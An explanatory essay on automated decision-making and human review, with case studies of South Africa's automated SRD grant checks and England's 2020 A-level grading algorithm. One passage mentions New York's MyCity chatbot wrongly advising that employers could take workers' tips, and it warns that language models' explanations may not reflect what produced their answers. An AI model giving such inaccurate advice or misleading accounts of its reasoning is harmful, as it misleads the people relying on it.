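# The "computer says no" problem: the case for human interpretation of automated decisions

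## The phrase, the argument and its terms

"Computer says no" is a British catchphrase for a refusal that staff pass on from a computer and will not explain or change. It became popular in 2004 through the BBC sketch show *Little Britain*, in which David Walliams played a bank clerk called Carol Beer. In *Their profit… whose loss?*, a *Sunday Herald* article of February 2005, the journalist Ian Fraser retold one of the sketches. A customer asks for a loan of £2,000, and Carol types into her terminal and replies, "Computer says no." She gives the same reply when the customer asks for a smaller loan and then for the manager. Fraser thought the joke worked because most viewers had experienced something similar at their own bank.

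The wording is older than the sketch. A segment of the East German anthology film *Our Time* (1970) was titled "Der Computer sagt: nein", and the phrase turned up in the American police series *Hill Street Blues* in 1981. The worry behind it is older still, and appears in Gordon R. Dickson's short story "Computers Don't Argue" (1965), told entirely in letters. Walter Child returns a damaged copy of *Kim*, priced at $4.98, to his book club, which sends him *Kidnapped* instead and keeps billing him. The debt grows to $15.66 and reaches a court, where the amount and a statute number are transposed on a punched card. Statute 1566 would be a criminal matter but does not exist, so the record is changed to 1567, kidnapping. Robert Louis Stevenson is recorded as the victim, and a further enquiry finds that he is dead. A judge who has only the computerised record sentences Child to death. His lawyer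 believes him and the warden offers to let him escape, but neither can correct the record, and the governor's pardon goes astray because of a wrong routing number.

People now use the phrase about lenders who turn down the self-employed on a credit score without meeting them, companies whose records are out of date, and staff who keep to a script. In 2025 the former tennis player Pat Cash used it about failures of the electronic line judges at Wimbledon. People often mean that the computer was wrong, but the complaint still applies when it was right. Carol's customer may well be a bad risk, but has been given no reason that could be disputed and has nobody who could act on a dispute.

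### Output and decision

Suppose that a bank lends only to people who score 600 or more, and that its program gives a self-employed woman who wants a loan a score of 540. The 540 is an *output*, something that a computer system produces from its input, whether a score, a category, a match, a grade or a piece of text. The refusal is a *decision*, an act by which a person or an institution changes what someone may have or do. The bank turned the score into a refusal when it adopted the threshold, and it could have attached a smaller loan, a higher rate or an interview to the same score. If the bank sends the refusal without any employee weighing her case, it has made an *automated decision*. Carol's phrase obscures the difference between output and decision because it attributes the bank's refusal to the computer.

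How a system gets from input to output affects what anyone can explain afterwards. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz et al., 2026) sorts the systems that governments use into five classes, which fall into three broad kinds. In the oldest kind, programmers write the rules by hand, such as a rule to pay a benefit if income and savings are both below set limits. Someone with the code can in principle trace a refusal to a line in it, though thousands of intersecting rules can be too many for anyone to follow. Statistical systems derive the rule from past cases. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses one that scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts and turns the sum into a probability, and auditors can read the weights. They cannot interpret a large neural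 network this way, so they have to run test cases and examine the outputs.

*Language models*, the most recent kind, are AI systems that learn from text to answer questions and carry out tasks in words. An outside company has usually trained the model for general use, and the public body adapts it to the job, often with written instructions. The model can process a letter that doesn't fit the categories on a form. It can also produce an explanation on request, but Rystrøm and colleagues warn that the explanation may not reflect what produced the answer. New York City's MyCity chatbot, meant to guide business owners through local regulations, wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips.

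### The argument in four steps

The case against letting outputs stand in for human judgment runs as follows.

1. A computer system computes its output from recorded data, by a rule that someone wrote or a pattern that the system learned from earlier cases.
2. Applying the output to a person requires *contextualisation*: finding out what a recorded fact means in the circumstances of the person it concerns.
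3. Where values conflict, the data do not settle which of them should give way. Someone has to make a *value trade-off*, a choice in which more of one thing people care about means less of another.
4. Whoever decides must be able to give reasons and answer for the result. This is *accountability*: the duty to explain and justify a decision to others who can impose consequences.

Suppose the woman who scored 540 has a low score because her income halved for seven months last year. The record is accurate, but the drop could mean that her trade is failing or that she had a baby. Rystrøm and colleagues give a parallel from public benefits. They note that a rule that turns down anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment may discriminate against women on maternity leave, even though it looks neutral and anyone can read it. If the bank lowers its threshold to 560, it will lend to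 more people who will repay and to more who will default. It can use past records to help estimate both numbers, but not to decide how many defaults are worth accepting for one more good borrower. And if the woman asks why the bank refused her, telling her that she scored 540 explains little.

These steps make different kinds of claims, so an opponent would attack them differently. The claim about context is factual and depends on how often the record misleads and whether another field on the form, such as one for maternity leave, would correct it. The claim about values holds however accurate the machine becomes, but it does not by itself require a person to examine every case. The bank's board can choose 600 once and let the program apply it to everybody, and a defender of the program will add that this treats like cases alike. Accountability requires somebody to answer for the result,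 which an institution may manage even if a machine did all the sorting. The demand for a person to look at each case therefore depends heavily on contextualisation, especially the claim that a rule made in advance will misfit some people in ways its makers could not have listed.

### From the counter to the system

A board that fixes one threshold takes over choices that branch managers used to make. According to Eddie Keal, a banking specialist at IBM cited by Fraser, British banks began to neglect their branches in the 1990s, mesmerised by the savings from call centres and the internet. Inexperienced junior staff replaced the traditional managers, who had known their customers and had real autonomy in dealing with them.

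In public administration, that autonomy is called *discretion*, an official's authority to choose between lawful outcomes in a particular case. The American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that police officers, teachers and welfare workers have so much discretion that their everyday choices amount to public policy as citizens experience it. In 2002 Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how computers were changing this. An official who works through a screen has already lost some of the freedom that a paper form allowed. Rystrøm and colleagues summarise their "system-level bureaucracy" as one in which software contains the discretion that officials used to exercise case by case.

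This discretion passes to the people who turn a statute into code, decide what counts as income and set the cut-off, and who never meet an applicant. They may not realise that they are making policy. Florida, Texas and California all run their public benefits through hand-written eligibility software. Rystrøm and colleagues, drawing on legal scholarship about these platforms, trace their typical failures to wrongly coded rules and to distortions of policy inside the programs. A programmer's misreading of a rule harms everyone the rule covers, not just one caseworker's clients. But the software also standardises procedure and leaves a record, and an auditor will find a bad line of code more easily than a caseworker's private dislike of a client.

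This leaves Carol at the counter. The customer can talk to her, but that is not *human review*, in which a person with the information, time and authority to change an output examines it. She seems to have none of these, and no inclination to look for them. Even a reviewer who has all three may show *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice against better evidence.

### Cannot, should not, and who answers

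People who object to automated decisions often conflate three conclusions: that machines cannot judge, that they should not judge even if they could, and that they cannot hold the role of someone accountable for a judgment. A person can accept any one of these and reject the other two, and evidence for one may not support the others.

Much of the support for "cannot" goes back to Aristotle, who was writing about law. In *Of equity*, the tenth chapter of Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he observes that every law is general, but that nobody can make a correct general statement about some matters. The legislator therefore provides for the majority of cases, knowing that the law will not suit all of them. Aristotle places the fault "in the nature of the subject-matter", human action, rather than in the law or the lawgiver, so more careful drafting would not remove it. When an exception arises,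 the right course is to correct the deficiency as the lawgiver would have done if he had been present. Aristotle calls this equity and compares it to the leaden rule used by the builders of Lesbos, a measure soft enough to bend to the shape of each stone.

This counts heavily against a hand-coded system with nobody beside it who may bend the rule. It counts equally against a human official who applies a rule without considering the particular case, since Aristotle's objection is to the general rule, whoever or whatever applies it. The objection does not rule out a machine that can adapt a rule to the case. A language model that reads the loan applicant's letter about her baby is at least somewhat like the leaden rule, though whether it bends in the right places has to be tested. But equity in Aristotle's sense requires more than flexibility. It amends the law, and whoever amends a law on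 the lawgiver's behalf needs the standing to do so as well as good judgment about the case.

The claim that a machine should not make a decision needs an argument that still holds when the machine performs well. The law essay *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?* isolates this issue with a thought experiment in which someone has found an algorithm for the whole of the law. A computer can then settle even the hardest case by existing law, leaving no room for judicial discretion. The question is what would be lost or gained if computers decided every case.

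Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave an answer of this kind in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated some of a psychotherapist's conversation, and he was disturbed by how readily people saw human qualities in it. John McCarthy, a leading artificial intelligence researcher at Stanford, took the book to claim that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) protested that he had written the opposite, and that he saw no way to limit the intelligence a computer might in principle attain. He did hold that a computer acquires knowledge of the world differently from a person, and that its intelligence must therefore remain alien to some human affairs. But he confirmed as "genuinely a main point" that there are tasks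 computers should not do.

His main example was psychotherapy. McCarthy could not see what objection remained if a program cured people. Weizenbaum replied that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked at what price. He feared that patients of a machine would come to regard themselves as mere objects, and that human culture would pay dearly for the image of humanity that such treatment spread. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short summary of the book, puts a distinction between deciding and choosing at its centre. Deciding is computation, which a programmer can ultimately write down; choosing comes from judgment, which takes in emotions and other things outside mathematics. (Weizenbaum's "deciding" is thus closer to producing an output than to making a decision in the sense defined above.)

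His contemporaries raised objections that still apply. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, reduced the book to a short argument. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons; computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore whatever in human experience language cannot describe; so it is wrong to give computers tasks that call for understanding and empathy. Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, doubted that the moral premise was as obvious as it looked, because people sometimes want anonymous treatment, as when they vote. The objection has some force in banking too, where a customer may prefer a scoring program that takes no account of her accent to a manager who knows her family. Buchanan also noted that the argument, taken far enough, implies that the worst human decision maker is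 preferable to the best program. He found it more credible that programs are dangerous in the hands of poor managers. A competent manager understands the basis of a program's results and is able and willing to override them, which is easier if the program can display its line of reasoning and let users query its assumptions.

In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) disputed the claim that computers' different experience of the world must prevent them from understanding people. He answered that people who are deaf and blind arrive at views of the world surprisingly similar to everyone else's. The example shows that much of the usual sensory input can be missing without harming understanding. It is weaker evidence about computers, because deaf-blind people still have human bodies and grow up among other humans. McCarthy's argument about blame is stronger.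 He wrote that when someone puts wrong assumptions into a program and gets wrong answers, the assumptions deserve the criticism rather than rationality.

McCarthy and Weizenbaum were closer on lobotomy than either admitted. McCarthy preferred to say that the operation does not cure people, because it destroys essential parts of their personalities. On his view, an honest measure of its results would already include what worried Weizenbaum. But Weizenbaum located part of the damage outside the patient, in what a whole culture comes to believe about human beings. A clinical trial would not detect that, and it is hard to know what would. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James Moor (1979) sought a position between love and fear of computers and argued that empirical evidence should be a significant component in assessing them. If he is right, much of the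 dispute over "should not" has to be settled task by task, by comparing how people and machines actually perform. Weizenbaum's book gives little help with that. Sarasin (2022), rereading it more than forty years later, found its argument sweeping and contradictory.

Weizenbaum is more persuasive about who is responsible for a program's results. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) compares two sorts of program. Mathlab, an early system for applied mathematics, was based on explicit theory, so unless the program had an error, a user who thought a result was wrong was disagreeing with a specific piece of mathematics. Many of the programs that governments and armies relied on had no such theory. They were "enormous patchworks of programming techniques", so a person who doubted a result had nothing specific to dispute. According to Buchanan, Weizenbaum's 1976 book adds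 that managers and physicians do not feel responsible for the consequences of such programs. Later writers call the resulting problem a *responsibility gap* and claim that some harms done through automated systems cannot fairly be blamed on anyone.

*Computer says no* (Armstrong, 2016) contains part of a discussion at Nesta, a British innovation foundation. The chair, Lydia Nicholas, started from the position that a machine may not legally decide alone, and that someone has to tick a box at the end to accept the decision. She asked who is responsible when the system around that person is complex. Mireille Hildebrandt, a professor of law and technology, answered that the law need not go into the complexity. It can make the party best placed to take care pay for the damage people suffer, and leave that party to work out how to avoid paying. This is strict liability, which does not depend on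 blame. Ramon Amaro, a social scientist and engineer, then pointed out that it takes 168 people to operate one military drone, and asked which of them is responsible.

Hildebrandt's answer shows that a bank or a ministry can hold the office, so a machine need not. But this covers only part of what accountability requires, because a bank could compensate every customer it had wrongly refused and still be unable to tell any of them why they were refused.

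Burkhard Schafer, a legal theorist at Edinburgh, also warned against looking for someone to blame before asking whether things would have gone better without the technology. His university once heard an unconfirmed rumour that students had broken into the email system to read exam questions. It banned sending questions by email, but nobody had looked at the risks of paper, because everyone was used to them. Staff went back to printing the questions in open corridors, left the copies in unlocked offices while they went for coffee, and then put them in open pigeonholes.

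## What a bank deposit means: South Africa's automated grant checks

The Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant is a South African payment of R370 a month, about US$23, to adults aged 18 to 59 with little or no income. The government introduced it in May 2020 as temporary help during the Covid-19 lockdown. Until then, the country had offered nothing to working-age adults without work, according to a history of the grant on allAfrica. More than six years later, about eight million people receive it. To decide who qualifies, the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) runs applications through government databases and has banks check applicants' accounts every month.

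In January 2025 a High Court judge declared both checks unconstitutional, and the government appealed. Much of the dispute concerns records of money arriving in a bank account, so the case is a good test of the claim that someone has to find out what a record means. It also raises a version of Schafer's question, whether the refusals would have been any fairer if clerks had made them.

### From application to appeal

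Judge Leonard Twala sets out the rules in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). A person qualifies if she has "insufficient means", which the regulations define as receiving no more than R624 a month in income or financial support.

1. The applicant fills in an online form. It asks how she usually obtains basic necessities and how much money she received last month, including gifts and help from anyone.
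2. SASSA looks for her in the records of other public bodies, including the tax service, the student aid scheme and the Unemployment Insurance Fund (UIF). Her presence there may indicate that she has income or other support.
3. Her bank reports on her account. If more than R624 came in during the month, she fails the test. Where the bank and the databases disagree, the bank's answer prevails.
4. SASSA refuses or approves the application, and repeats the checks every month for those it approves.
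5. A refused applicant has 90 days to appeal online to an Independent Tribunal, whose members the minister appoints. She may not submit any evidence that she did not give SASSA when she applied.

The last rule is harsher than it looks because the online form doesn't let an applicant attach additional documents, such as a letter or an invoice, and on appeal it is too late to submit them.

The limit of R624 dates from August 2022, when it matched the official food poverty line. By 2023 the line had risen to R760, but the limit had not changed.

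### One deposit, several meanings

Suppose a 45-year-old man has no job and lives on the grant. His mother dies in June, and four relatives each pay R500 into his account towards her funeral. He withdraws the R2,000 and gives it to the undertaker. The software adds up his June deposits and compares the R2,000 with the R624 limit, and SASSA refuses him the grant. The bank's figures are accurate, but he had no more to live on in June than in May.

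The same R2,000 could have been a loan he would have to repay. It could have been a payout from a *stokvel*, a savings club whose members pay in regularly and often take turns collecting the pot, in which case much of the money was already his. A neighbour without a bank account could have asked him to receive her wages. Or he could have earned it on a building site and not declared it, which is what the check is meant to detect. The bank may hold much the same record in every case: an amount, a date and perhaps a sender's name.

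Some real refusals look very similar. The newspaper Daily Maverick interviewed a woman who had agreed to receive and withdraw money for a friend in Rustenburg, whose children lived in another town and had no bank accounts. SASSA refused her the grant because it believed she had another source of income. The paper also spoke to Matshidiso Welkom, 42, who was refused because the father of her children, a mine worker, paid R700 in maintenance.

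SASSA could interpret any of these deposits only if it knew what the money was for, whether the applicant could spend it on herself and whether more was likely to come. She usually knows all this but her bank usually doesn't, and more computing power would not help the bank find out.

### What the High Court decided

The Institute for Economic Justice (IEJ), a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, which organises grant recipients, brought the case with affidavits from 79 grant applicants. The two organisations relied on the constitutional rights to equality and social assistance, not on a right to have a person review an automated decision.

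In 2022, the government moved the grant from disaster law to ordinary social assistance law. According to the judgment, applications fell between March and April from over 15.8 million to just over 8.1 million, and approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. (The history on allAfrica gives the number who qualified under the new rules as 5.2 million.) Twala records it as undisputed that the stringent new criteria caused the fall in applications and approvals.

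These numbers are weaker evidence against the bank check than they appear. The new regulations also cut the income limit from R595 to R350 and made online application compulsory, and everybody had to apply again. SASSA approved about 69% of applications both before and after the change, so the fall in approvals matches the fall in applications. Some people may have stayed away because they expected the bank check to exclude them, but others may not have known they had to reapply, or may have been unable to. The figures for March 2023 look more like the effect of a strict test. By then the number of applicants was back up to 14 million, and SASSA approved 8.3 million of them, or 59%, even though the limit had gone up to R624.

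Twala largely agreed with the two organisations on the meaning of income. SASSA had treated everything an applicant received as income or financial support, even money held for someone else. He held that income means regular money from work, business or investments, and that financial support means other regular money that the recipient benefits from and has a legal right to receive. Money collected for a funeral does not meet either definition.

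This definition also excludes money that an applicant receives but has no legal right to, so a man whose brother sends him R3,000 every month out of kindness can still qualify. The National Treasury, which had joined the case to oppose it, argued that ignoring substantial gifts and loans would lead to senseless results. Twala replied that the Constitution puts the duty to provide social assistance on the state, not on individuals, so help from relatives does not release the state from it. The disagreement is a value trade-off between supporting everyone who has no means of their own and concentrating a limited budget on those who have least to live on, so better information about the brother's payments would not resolve it.

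Twala found the bank check unfair and unreasonable because it ignores why money was deposited. It also works poorly for people who share an account with their family or have none. Treasury had called the check an invaluable reform and said no other method could prove a person's income as reliably. Twala called it a "blunt instrument", a phrase he attributed to SASSA's own reports. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, because departments do not update them regularly. The state wanted applicants to correct their own entries, which Twala thought absurd.

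He also rejected the requirement to apply online. Applicants for the other means-tested grants can go to a SASSA office, while the state suggested that SRD applicants without smartphones borrow one from a friend, a relative or the local chief. In SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026), the two organisations claim that the online system shuts out roughly 14% of eligible people. The state conceded in court that the appeal procedure was too narrow.

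Twala held that the state was using these barriers to reduce the number of recipients and save money. The government had estimated that more than 18.3 million people had insufficient means but budgeted for 10.5 million, which he called unconscionable.

But the judgment does not show a general preference for officials over computers. Twala objected that the regulations gave officials "unfettered discretion" when the bank and the databases disagreed, which he thought was not allowed where constitutional rights were at stake. He also upheld the form's questions about gifts and help, because SASSA can ask about all of an applicant's money and then exclude what does not count.

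Twala's order declared both checks invalid and adopted the two definitions. It added "or at the offices of the Agency" to the rule on applications and removed the word "not" from the rule that barred new evidence on appeal. It also declared the R624 limit and the R370 payment invalid, and gave the minister four months to produce a plan for raising them. SASSA also had four months to plan how to pay approved people promptly, since both sides agreed that 10% to 15% of them went unpaid each month. The order does not require an official to examine every application.

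### How many refusals were wrong

The largest admitted errors came from the databases. In the first round of applications in 2020, SASSA rejected 3.3 million, 2.1 million of them because the applicant appeared in the UIF's records. SASSA later said that up to 85% of those 2.1 million refusals, or almost 1.8 million, may have been wrong, according to the history on allAfrica.

The two organisations also relied on an October 2021 report by the Southern African Labour and Development Research Unit and a Treasury team. It suggested a false rejection rate of 35%, or 4.5 million of the 13 million eligible people. The report estimated this rate from how often people move in and out of work and the age of the unemployment data, which was one to two years old. It did not count actual refusals, and it predates the monthly bank test that all applicants have faced since 2022.

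Later figures come mainly from parties to the case. Howson, Baduza and colleagues (2025), who work for the IEJ, estimated in *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer* that about half of the target population was excluded. At the appeal hearing in 2026, the two organisations claimed that the databases wrongly excluded 33% and that the tribunal rejected 99% of appeals (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). They had earlier said that between 0.5% and 0.83% of appeals lodged from July to October 2022 had succeeded, a figure cited by Bizcommunity.

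The Institute for Economic Justice's *IEJ and PTG file replying affidavit in SRD grant court case* suggests why a tribunal may reject 99% of appeals: an appeal merely repeats the verification that the applicant is complaining about. This is simpler and more plausible than nearly all the original decisions being correct, since the state itself accepts that the data are out of date. But none of these figures isolates the refusals in which the bank reported a real deposit and SASSA misread it, so the number of people in the bereaved son's position is unknown.

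### The objection from scale and cost

The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the state's case on 25 August 2026. Herman van Eeden, counsel for the Department of Social Development and SASSA, said that about 15 million people were on the SRD system, not all of them eligible. He argued that replacing the automated process with one that required human intervention would lead to "administrative paralysis", according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. He added that SASSA needs to verify people's means quickly because it awards the grant month by month.

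Simple arithmetic supports him. If officials spent ten minutes a month on each of 15 million people, they would need 2.5 million hours, the full working time of more than 15,000 officials. This allows nothing for queues, travel or missing documents. The money is for food, so a careful decision that arrives two months late may do more harm than a crude one that arrives on time. (The automated system has had delays of its own. Payments under the 2022 rules began only in mid-June, because SASSA first had to procure banking services for the checks.)

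Treasury's counsel, Gilbert Marcus, argued that any reasonable system for distributing public money needs safeguards, that no system is perfect and that "some compromises have to be made". Treasury had told the High Court that without the bank test the grant would in effect become universal and go to people who did not need it. This objection to the order is serious, because once both checks are gone the regulations leave SASSA with only the applicant's own declaration and a questionnaire. Software could process those easily enough. The main danger is that SASSA would have little means of catching applicants who lied.

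Fraud is a problem for the grant, but a deposit check does little to stop the best-documented kind. In October 2024 two computer science students at Stellenbosch University found that fraudsters were applying with the identity numbers of people who had just turned 18. SASSA told people who suspected this had happened to them to undergo biometric checks. Many legitimate recipients then struggled to complete them, and some waited months to regain access to their grants.

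Marcus also told the court that the changes could cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year, compared with the roughly R250 billion the state was spending on all social grants in 2024. That range depends on how far the payment and the income limit rise, and does not measure the cost of human review. The High Court judgment contains a more relevant figure, Treasury's warning about a narrower definition of income, but gives two versions of it: spending would rise *by* up to R60 billion a year, or *to* R60 billion. The second is more plausible, because an extra R60 billion would pay R370 a month to about 13.5 million more people, taking the total well past the 18.3 million who qualify. Twala thought the state's costings were highly speculative, but even the lower version of Treasury's estimate implies that SASSA's definition of income keeps millions of people off the grant.

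The appeal judges pressed the state hardest on access. Judge Pieter Meyer asked why SASSA offices could not help "people without the means to even buy a cellphone". The state pointed to its self-help kiosks and outreach programmes. *SASSA tells court measures are in place to improve SRD grant access* (SABC News, 2026) reports that the state also cited free call centres where applicants can reach a person. Jason Brickhill, representing the two organisations, answered that in-person applications would be an extra option for a minority and would not replace the online system. He said that if the government wanted fewer recipients, it should change the criteria openly.

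The court reserved judgment and had still not ruled by 25 November 2026. That day, Damons (2026) reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the department could not finalise its policy on a permanent replacement for the grant until the court ruled. The current grant runs until March 2028, according to a longer version of her report on allAfrica.

### The rule or the machine

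Human review would not have helped the bereaved son if the clerk had followed SASSA's definition of income. Even if the clerk believed the undertaker's invoice, R2,000 would still be more than R624. Critics nevertheless often blame the lack of human review. *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* (Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa, 2026) argues that without it the automated check misses the true context of informal livelihoods.

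The tribunal is already close to this experiment, because people sit on it. Raiters, who speaks for #PayTheGrants in Daily Maverick's *SOCIAL [IN]SECURITY*, took cases of misread deposits to the tribunal without success. "They don't care where the money comes from," she said. Mark Gaffley, a legal scholar at the University of the Witwatersrand, agrees that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful. In the Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD court case synopsis* (2023), the two organisations put the over-broad definition of income first in their list of flaws.

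The government's reasons for the bank test also point to a human choice. The department said it had R44 billion to reach 10.5 million people in 2022, and that it introduced the test to stay within that amount. Kelle Howson of the IEJ similarly argues in Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026) that the barriers came after Treasury had fixed the budget, which was not based on how many people were in need. In August 2022 the government raised the limit from R350 to R624 and kept the automated check. By October SASSA was paying about 7.5 million people a month, roughly two million more than had qualified in April, though some of the increase may be people who reapplied late.

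Automation still caused some of the harm. Without software, SASSA could not have enforced its definition so thoroughly, because a government could hardly hire enough clerks to total every applicant's deposits each month. The two organisations also alleged that, among other faults, the bank check registered income when no money had arrived and counted payments within a household twice.

Better data would prevent many of the wrong refusals without anyone speaking to the applicant. If the UIF kept its records current, a woman who lost her job last year would not look employed. Raiters describes people whom SASSA refused because it had made up for a missed payment by paying them two months' grants at once, and two payments of R370 come to R740, which is over the limit. She says SASSA has refused others because their child support grant now goes into their own bank account. SASSA makes both kinds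 of payment itself, so a program could match the deposits against SASSA's own records and not count them as income.

If the program counted only deposits that recur over several months, as Twala's definition suggests, it would ignore the single R2,000 deposit of funeral money. Irregular earnings are harder to write a rule for. Someone who makes R1,200 in one month and nothing in the next three fails the test once and passes three times, although her average is R300 a month. But averaging can also cause errors, and in Australia's Robodebt scheme it produced false debts.

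Neither remedy would help the woman who receives money for her friend's children. If the friend sends it every month, it looks like regular income, and a rule based on regularity will exclude her more reliably than before. Welkom's R700 is hard to classify because it is regular and the father presumably has a legal duty to pay it, but it is for the children, and Twala's definition counts only money that "benefits the recipient". A legislator could settle that point for everyone by exempting child maintenance, but SASSA would still have to find out which deposits were maintenance.

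Somebody therefore has to ask applicants about their deposits, but not 15 million times a month. SASSA could text only those whose refusal depends on a deposit it cannot explain. Their answers would be hard to judge, because a man with undeclared wages can also say that the money was a loan. A proper investigation could easily cost more than the R370 at stake. SASSA could accept most explanations and audit a sample, which would let some false claims through, or it could demand documents, which would exclude people with informal arrangements.

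The state's defence relies on appeals to correct wrong refusals. Van Eeden acknowledged that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, and said that they could appeal and have their information corrected. Treasury gave the same answer in the High Court about refusals based on the bank check. An appeal can correct such a refusal only if the applicant may explain the deposit and produce the undertaker's invoice, and if the tribunal's members have the authority to decide that the money was not income.

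## England's 2020 exam grades and the choice between values

SASSA could have asked an applicant what a deposit was for, but nobody could find out what grade a pupil in England would have got in an exam that never took place. On 18 March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's A-levels because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Pupils usually take these exams at 18, and universities use the grades to choose their students. About 275,000 pupils had entered and still needed grades. Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, chose a statistical model to calculate them, and the government abandoned the results within days of their release in August.

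The affair is mainly relevant to the third step of the argument, the claim that data cannot determine which of several values should be given up when they conflict. Ofqual had written down what it wanted the grades to achieve, consulted the public on those aims and published its formula, so we can see who chose between the values and where in the process they did so.

### From a ranking to a grade

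The formula appears in Ofqual's 319-page technical report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, published on results day. Ofqual had asked teachers to estimate the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved in each subject and to rank the school's candidates in that subject.

The model relied more on teachers' rankings of their pupils than on the grades they estimated. Earlier research had found that about half of teachers' estimated grades were right, a third too high and a sixth too low. But the estimates correlated quite strongly with the real results, at between 0.76 and 0.85, where 1 is perfect. A teacher who estimates every pupil one grade too high can still rank them all correctly. The model therefore kept the rankings and, for most pupils, ignored the estimated grades.

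To work out how many of each grade a school should get, the exam boards began with its results in the same subject over the previous three years. They then adjusted for *prior attainment*, which for A-levels means the pupils' average grade in their GCSEs, the exams they had taken at 16. The central equation is:

Pₖⱼ = cₖⱼ + rⱼ (qₖⱼ − pₖⱼ)

- Pₖⱼ is the predicted share of pupils at school *j* who get grade *k* or better in 2020.
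- cₖⱼ is the share of the school's past pupils who got grade *k* or better.
- qₖⱼ is the share of the 2020 pupils who would get grade *k* or better if they did as well as pupils across the country with similar GCSE results.
- pₖⱼ is the same national expectation for the school's past pupils.
- rⱼ is the proportion of pupils with usable GCSE records, either among the past pupils or among those of 2020, whichever is lower.

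The difference between q and p measures how much stronger or weaker the 2020 group is than its predecessors. In Ofqual's own example, 6.7% of a school's past pupils got an A*, the top grade. Based on GCSE results, 5.2% of those past pupils (p) and 6.5% of the 2020 group (q) would be expected to get one. With r at 0.89, the prediction for 2020 is 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2), or 7.9%. The school has 35 pupils, so this comes to 2.8 of them, and the first three in the ranking get an A*.

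The boards continued down each ranking in this way until the school's grades matched the prediction as closely as a whole number of pupils allowed. They then adjusted the cut-offs nationally to bring each subject's results close to a national prediction, which could change the grades of pupils right beside a boundary. Ofqual made the method binding on the boards in its *Requirements for the calculation of results in summer 2020*.

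### The best pupil in a class of 20

Suppose that 60 pupils at a school took A-level chemistry over the three years and none got an A*. The 2020 class has 20 pupils, with GCSE results similar to those of the earlier pupils. Then q equals p, the adjustment is zero, and the class gets the old grade distribution.

| Grade | Past pupils (of 60) | Share with this grade or better | Places in the 2020 ranking |
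|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0 | 0% | none |
| A | 9 | 15% | 1–3 |
| B | 15 | 40% | 4–8 |
| C | 18 | 70% | 9–14 |
| D | 12 | 90% | 15–18 |
| E | 3 | 95% | 19 |
| U (fail) | 3 | 100% | 20 |

The teachers may have predicted an A* for the first pupil and a pass for the last, but the equation doesn't use their predictions. The first pupil gets an A, and the last fails because one in twenty past pupils failed.

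Outstanding GCSE results would not be enough to get the first pupil an A* either. In the subject that Ofqual uses as an illustration, 36.1% of pupils in the top tenth at GCSE went on to get an A*, compared with 0.5% of those in the fifth tenth. If she is in the top tenth and has taken the place of someone in the fifth, the class's expected share of A*s rises by 1.8 percentage points. In a class of 20, that is 0.36 of a pupil, which rounds to zero. Only the national adjustment of the cut-offs could still give her an A*. Ofqual stressed that no pupil's own GCSE results dictated her grade, since the model used them only to describe groups.

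The boards treated classes that were too small for statistics differently. They took the harmonic mean of the school's entry in 2020 and its total entry in the past years, an average that is closer to the smaller number. If this average was below 5, pupils received their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, the equation alone set the distribution, and in between the boards blended the two. With 8 pupils in 2020 and 24 before, the average is 12 and the teachers' grades count for 30%. If our chemist had been in a class of three, at a school with nine past pupils, the average would have been 4.5 and she would have kept her A*.

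### What the grades looked like

The boards lowered about 281,000 of the teachers' A-level grades (39.1%), raised 2.2% and left 58.7% unchanged. Most of the changes were by a single grade. Ofqual pointed out that 96.4% of final grades were within one grade of what the teachers had submitted, but a student can lose a university place by missing one grade.

Even so, results overall were better than in 2019. The share of entries with an A or A* rose from 25.2% to 27.6%, but the gain was uneven. At independent (fee-charging) schools the share rose by 4.7 percentage points, to 48.6%. At state comprehensives it rose by 2.0 points, to 21.8%, and at sixth-form and further education colleges by only 0.3, to 20.8%. Because independent schools started so much higher, their proportional gain was close to that of comprehensives (about 11% compared with about 10%), but the colleges gained much less on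 either measure.

The exception for small classes probably explains much of this, because teachers' grades were generous and large colleges seldom qualified to use them. The exception certainly affected subjects differently. The share of A and A* grades rose by 16.5 percentage points in music, where the equation alone set the grades at only 3.2% of schools, but by 0.8 points in mathematics, where it did so at 70.9% of schools.

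Ofqual had tested the model by using it to predict 2019 results. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade of the real result, excluding schools with fewer than ten candidates. This is a loose standard, since a B counts as a success for a pupil who earned an A. Exact matches were about as common as agreement between an ordinary examiner and a senior one on the grade a pupil's work deserves, which is less common than many pupils suppose. However, Ofqual assumed in this test that teachers had ranked their pupils correctly. Some teachers must have made mistakes in 2020, so the real accuracy was probably lower.

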